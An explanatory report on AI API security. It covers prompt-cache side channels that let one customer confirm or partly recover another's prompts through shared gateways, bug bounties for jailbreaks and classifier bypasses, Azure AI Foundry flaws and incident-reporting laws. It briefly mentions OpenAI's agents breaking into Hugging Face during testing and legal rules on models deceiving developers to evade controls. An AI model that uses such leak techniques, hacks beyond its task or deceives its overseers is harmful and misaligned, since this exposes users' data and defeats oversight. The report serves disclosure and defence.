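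The researchers reported their findings to the companies in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publication. To their knowledge, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model. The timings had also revealed that this model reads text in one direction, like a chat model, which OpenAI had never published.

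Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct anyone's prompt word by word. One wrong guess makes the guesses after it useless, and the API also caches each guess, so a later fast reply may only reflect the attacker's own earlier request.

Later audits found a gap in the repairs. In November and December 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found that all three kept direct customers' caches apart. Fahey then sent the requests through OpenRouter, a commercial model gateway that forwards many customers' prompts with its own API keys. Each provider treated OpenRouter as a single organisation, so OpenRouter's customers shared a cache again.

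The evidence was strong for Groq and Fireworks. For OpenAI, only 4.8 per cent of the test requests reused another account's text. That was below the 50 per cent Fahey had set as the threshold for a positive result, but random letters should never match. The sharing disappeared when each customer supplied their own provider key.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test that relies on the number of cached tokens in each response instead of its speed. The test takes four requests from two customers, here called Alice and Bob. *KeyPooling* reports these counts through the gateways NewAPI and LiteLLM, with OpenAI as the provider.

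| Request | Cached tokens, both customers behind one key | Cached tokens, keys with separate caches |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends a new text | 0 | 0 |
| Bob sends the same text | 1,408 | 0 |
| Alice repeats it | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Bob sends an unrelated text | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the leak. The third confirms that caching was working, since a zero for Bob could otherwise mean that it wasn't. The fourth confirms that the service doesn't report a hit for every request.

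Sun and colleagues ran five open-source gateways. None gave each customer a separate provider key by default, and all five leaked in this way with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers also examined 28 widely used commercial models on OpenRouter. Twelve leaked on at least one route, and one didn't leak on the route they tested. They either got no clear result for the other fifteen or didn't test them.

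They also recovered more text than Gu and colleagues. On one commercial route, they recovered an eight-word sequence in 258 requests, including controls. They knew each word was one of four candidates, which left 65,536 possible sequences. With 2,048 candidates per word, the same method would need about 98,000 requests, and a rate limit or an alert on many nearly identical prompts might stop it. Few real secrets can be narrowed to four candidates per word, so for now the risk is mainly that a stranger confirms a text they already have.

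A provider can check its own records for this leak without timing requests. Its servers can log which account created each cached entry and which account read it, and no organisation should read an entry that another created. This check can't detect leaks between customers who share a gateway's account.

Gateways can't easily fix the problem alone either. Sun and colleagues explain that OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway with thousands of customers has to let some of them share a cache. Providers could let gateways label each customer's requests and guarantee that customers with different labels never share a cache. The researchers found no provider that offered this.

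Separating caches also costs money. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the savings from caching, because different people rarely send prompts with the same long opening. But *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to 30 per cent of requests reused text across users, and coding agents now begin every session with pages of standard instructions. In Sun and colleagues' model, complete separation made prompts 2.3 to 3.1 times as expensive. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them raised the cost by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent.

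### Tests, bounties and automated code review

The four-request test takes seconds, so a provider can run it after every release, alongside the two-account tests that would have caught Lovable's mistake. Companies hire penetration testers to find faults that no existing test covers. OpenAI says on its security pages that outside firms regularly test its API and business products. A customer can't judge much from such a statement without knowing which endpoints the testers examined, how long they had and what they found.

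Bug bounties let anyone who follows the rules look for flaws and report them for a reward. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its top payment from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. Google started a separate programme for its AI products in October 2025, offering up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws and up to $30,000 for an unusually good report. Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for flaws in its assistant, Copilot. In December 2025, it also made critical flaws in all its online services eligible by default, even where the faulty code came from another company. This last change is the most useful for monitoring because it also covers services that nobody thought to list.

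OpenAI's security bounty and Google's AI programme don't pay for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Engineers can't patch a model's susceptibility to these prompts the way they can quickly add a missing permission check. Anthropic has run separate bounties for jailbreaks, including one in 2025 that paid up to $25,000 for a general method of defeating its classifiers. A researcher whose finding resembles both a security flaw and a jailbreak, such as a way to make a model disclose another customer's data, may not know where to report it.

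Microsoft said it paid $17 million to 344 researchers in the year to June 2025. A total that large suggests that outsiders find many flaws the company's own staff miss, but it doesn't show how many remain.

Providers also use AI models to search their own code for flaws. In August 2025, Anthropic described an automated reviewer that reads each proposed change before it goes live. It had found two serious flaws in the company's internal tools, which engineers then fixed. One would have let an outsider run commands. OpenAI announced its own system, Aardvark, in October 2025 after using it internally for months, and claimed it found 92 per cent of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test programs. OpenAI chose the programs, and the figure doesn't account for false alarms.

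Google's number from the same month is easier to check. Its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and anyone can read the fixes. But they were fixes to other people's software, and neither they nor Anthropic's two examples measure how safe a provider's own API is.

Code reviewers would have a fair chance of spotting an endpoint with no login check. They are much less likely to spot a leak through a shared cache behind a gateway, because the provider's code and the gateway's code each work as intended, and the leak arises only when someone connects them.

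### A flaw only Microsoft could repair

Azure AI Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building and running AI applications and agents. On 17 September 2026, Microsoft disclosed that an important function of the platform had no authentication, so an unauthorized user could gain privileges through the network. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) quotes the advisory, in which Microsoft describes the flaw in one sentence and credits security researcher Rémy Marot with finding it.

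The flaw, CVE-2026-85889, has the maximum severity score of 10. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85889* (2026), a copy of the public record, lists the factors in that score. The attack was easy, required no account or help from a user, and could cause damage beyond the faulty component.

Customers had nothing to install because Foundry runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft announced the flaw in September, after fixing it, so the fix may have come before that month. The advisory as quoted doesn't identify the function or give the dates the flaw appeared and Marot reported it, so outsiders can't calculate how long the flaw was open.

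Researchers can see what a fix changed in software that runs on customers' computers by comparing the old and new versions, but they can't do this with a hosted service because the old version is no longer available. Marot could check that the original method no longer works, and customers could search their own logs for unusual administrative activity. Microsoft reported no evidence of exploitation, but only Microsoft has the records needed to confirm this.

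Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that cloud companies used to disclose flaws in hosted services only when customers had to act, so customers might never have heard of the rest. Since June 2024, Microsoft has published a CVE entry for every critical flaw in its own hosted services, even if customers don't need to do anything.

Under this policy, Microsoft has regularly disclosed flaws in its AI services. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32213* (2026) records another flaw in Foundry with a score of 10, a faulty authorization check disclosed in April. Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), published in May, concerns agents that customers publish from Foundry to Microsoft 365. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45499* (2026) lists a flaw in Azure OpenAI, disclosed in July with a score of 9.9, that let an outsider with an account make Microsoft's server send requests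 on their behalf.

Microsoft disclosed 18 flaws in its cloud services on the same day as Marot's, seven of them with a CVSS score of 10.0 (三村, 2026, *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正 7件がCVSS 10.0、顧客側の更新作業は不要(CVE-2026-85889)他*). One was a second, milder flaw in Foundry for which working demonstration code existed. Earlier in September, Microsoft had fixed a record 974 flaws across all its products. The counts could be high because the software is getting worse or because searches for flaws are getting better, and the entries are too short to tell which.

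### When outsiders have to take the provider's word

A case from August shows how little outsiders can check what a provider reports. Robert Fitzpatrick, an engineer at Microsoft, found a flaw with a CVSS severity score of 10 in Entra ID, the company's identity service, that could have let an attacker run code on it without logging in. Microsoft's notice marked the flaw as exploited, and Help Net Security's *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)* (2026) reported this. The next day Microsoft changed the entry from "Yes" to "No", according to @IT's *Entra IDにCVSS 10.0の脆弱性 認証不要でコード実行の恐れ、必要な対策は?* (2026). The correction was probably honest, but customers had no independent way to check which version was right.

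A provider may also block an attack quickly but take months to fix the underlying flaw. In November 2025, Wiz, the company that found DeepSeek's open database, told Microsoft about a flaw in its hosted database service Cosmos DB. Microsoft blocked the attack route within 48 hours. The Hacker News' *Azure Cosmos DB Flaw Exposed Platform-Wide Key That Could Access Any Database* (2026) reports that Microsoft did not remove the underlying weakness, a single key that could open any customer's database, until July 2026. Copilot stores users' conversations in Cosmos DB, so the flaw may have exposed those too. Microsoft says its review found no unauthorised activity except Wiz's tests.

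The provider also decides what counts as a flaw. In March 2026, the researcher Justin O'Leary reported that a customer's employee with a limited backup role could take over a cluster of machines on Azure. Microsoft rejected the report, arguing that the attacker would already need administrator access. The CERT Coordination Center, an independent body that handles such reports, confirmed the problem, but Microsoft assigns the CVE numbers for its own products and declined to issue one. Хакер's *Исследователь утверждает, что Microsoft отклонила сообщение о критической уязвимости в Azure* (2026) adds that O'Leary's method later stopped working and that new permission checks appeared, though Microsoft denies changing anything.

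In November 2026, Microsoft privately told customers that attackers had used a flaw in the API of Entra Connect Health, a monitoring service, to read administrators' email addresses and details of companies' accounts. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026) reports the dates given in the notification. Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July, noticed it 109 days later on 9 November, and fixed it on 19 November. Detection took longer than at Lovable. An administrator who received the notice wrote that there was no public advisory or CVE entry yet.

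### Which incidents the law requires providers to report

Three laws require some AI companies to report incidents to a government. The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, which SB 53 defines as models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

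| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
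| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 also gives a developer only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For the first row, a voluntary code of practice replaces "undue delay" with specific deadlines. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promise a first report within 2 days if their model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

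The legal definitions of an incident exclude most of what goes wrong with APIs. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's list of critical safety incidents is narrower. It includes stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and losing control of a model, but only if somebody is hurt as a result. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Before New York's law took effect, the state amended it so that its definition largely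 follows California's.

By these standards, California would not have required a report about Lovable's exposed projects, the stolen Azure keys, the distillation of Claude or the portable reasoning blocks, even if they had all happened there this year, because nobody was physically hurt and nobody took a model's weights. The outsiders who reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's login had access to the model's answers, which isn't access to its weights. None of the three laws covers a flaw like the one in Azure AI Foundry as long as nobody exploits it.

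The EU's terms are more open to interpretation. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a large leak of chats might qualify. But the Act addresses incidents that a model or AI system causes, and leaving a database without a password is an ordinary mistake by the people who set it up. The unauthorised use of Mythos might count as a cybersecurity breach under the code of practice, depending on how serious the AI Office considers it.

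The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest to classify. OpenAI's agents broke into another company without hurting anyone, so its status under California's law would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls. The law exempts tests designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exemption may not apply.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or establishes that it has happened, so a company that takes 109 days to notice an intrusion still meets them all if it reports the intrusion the next day.

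The GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, is more useful for leaks of personal data. A company that decides how and why to use people's data must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. When an API provider processes prompts on behalf of a business customer, as it usually does, it must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer reports to the authority.
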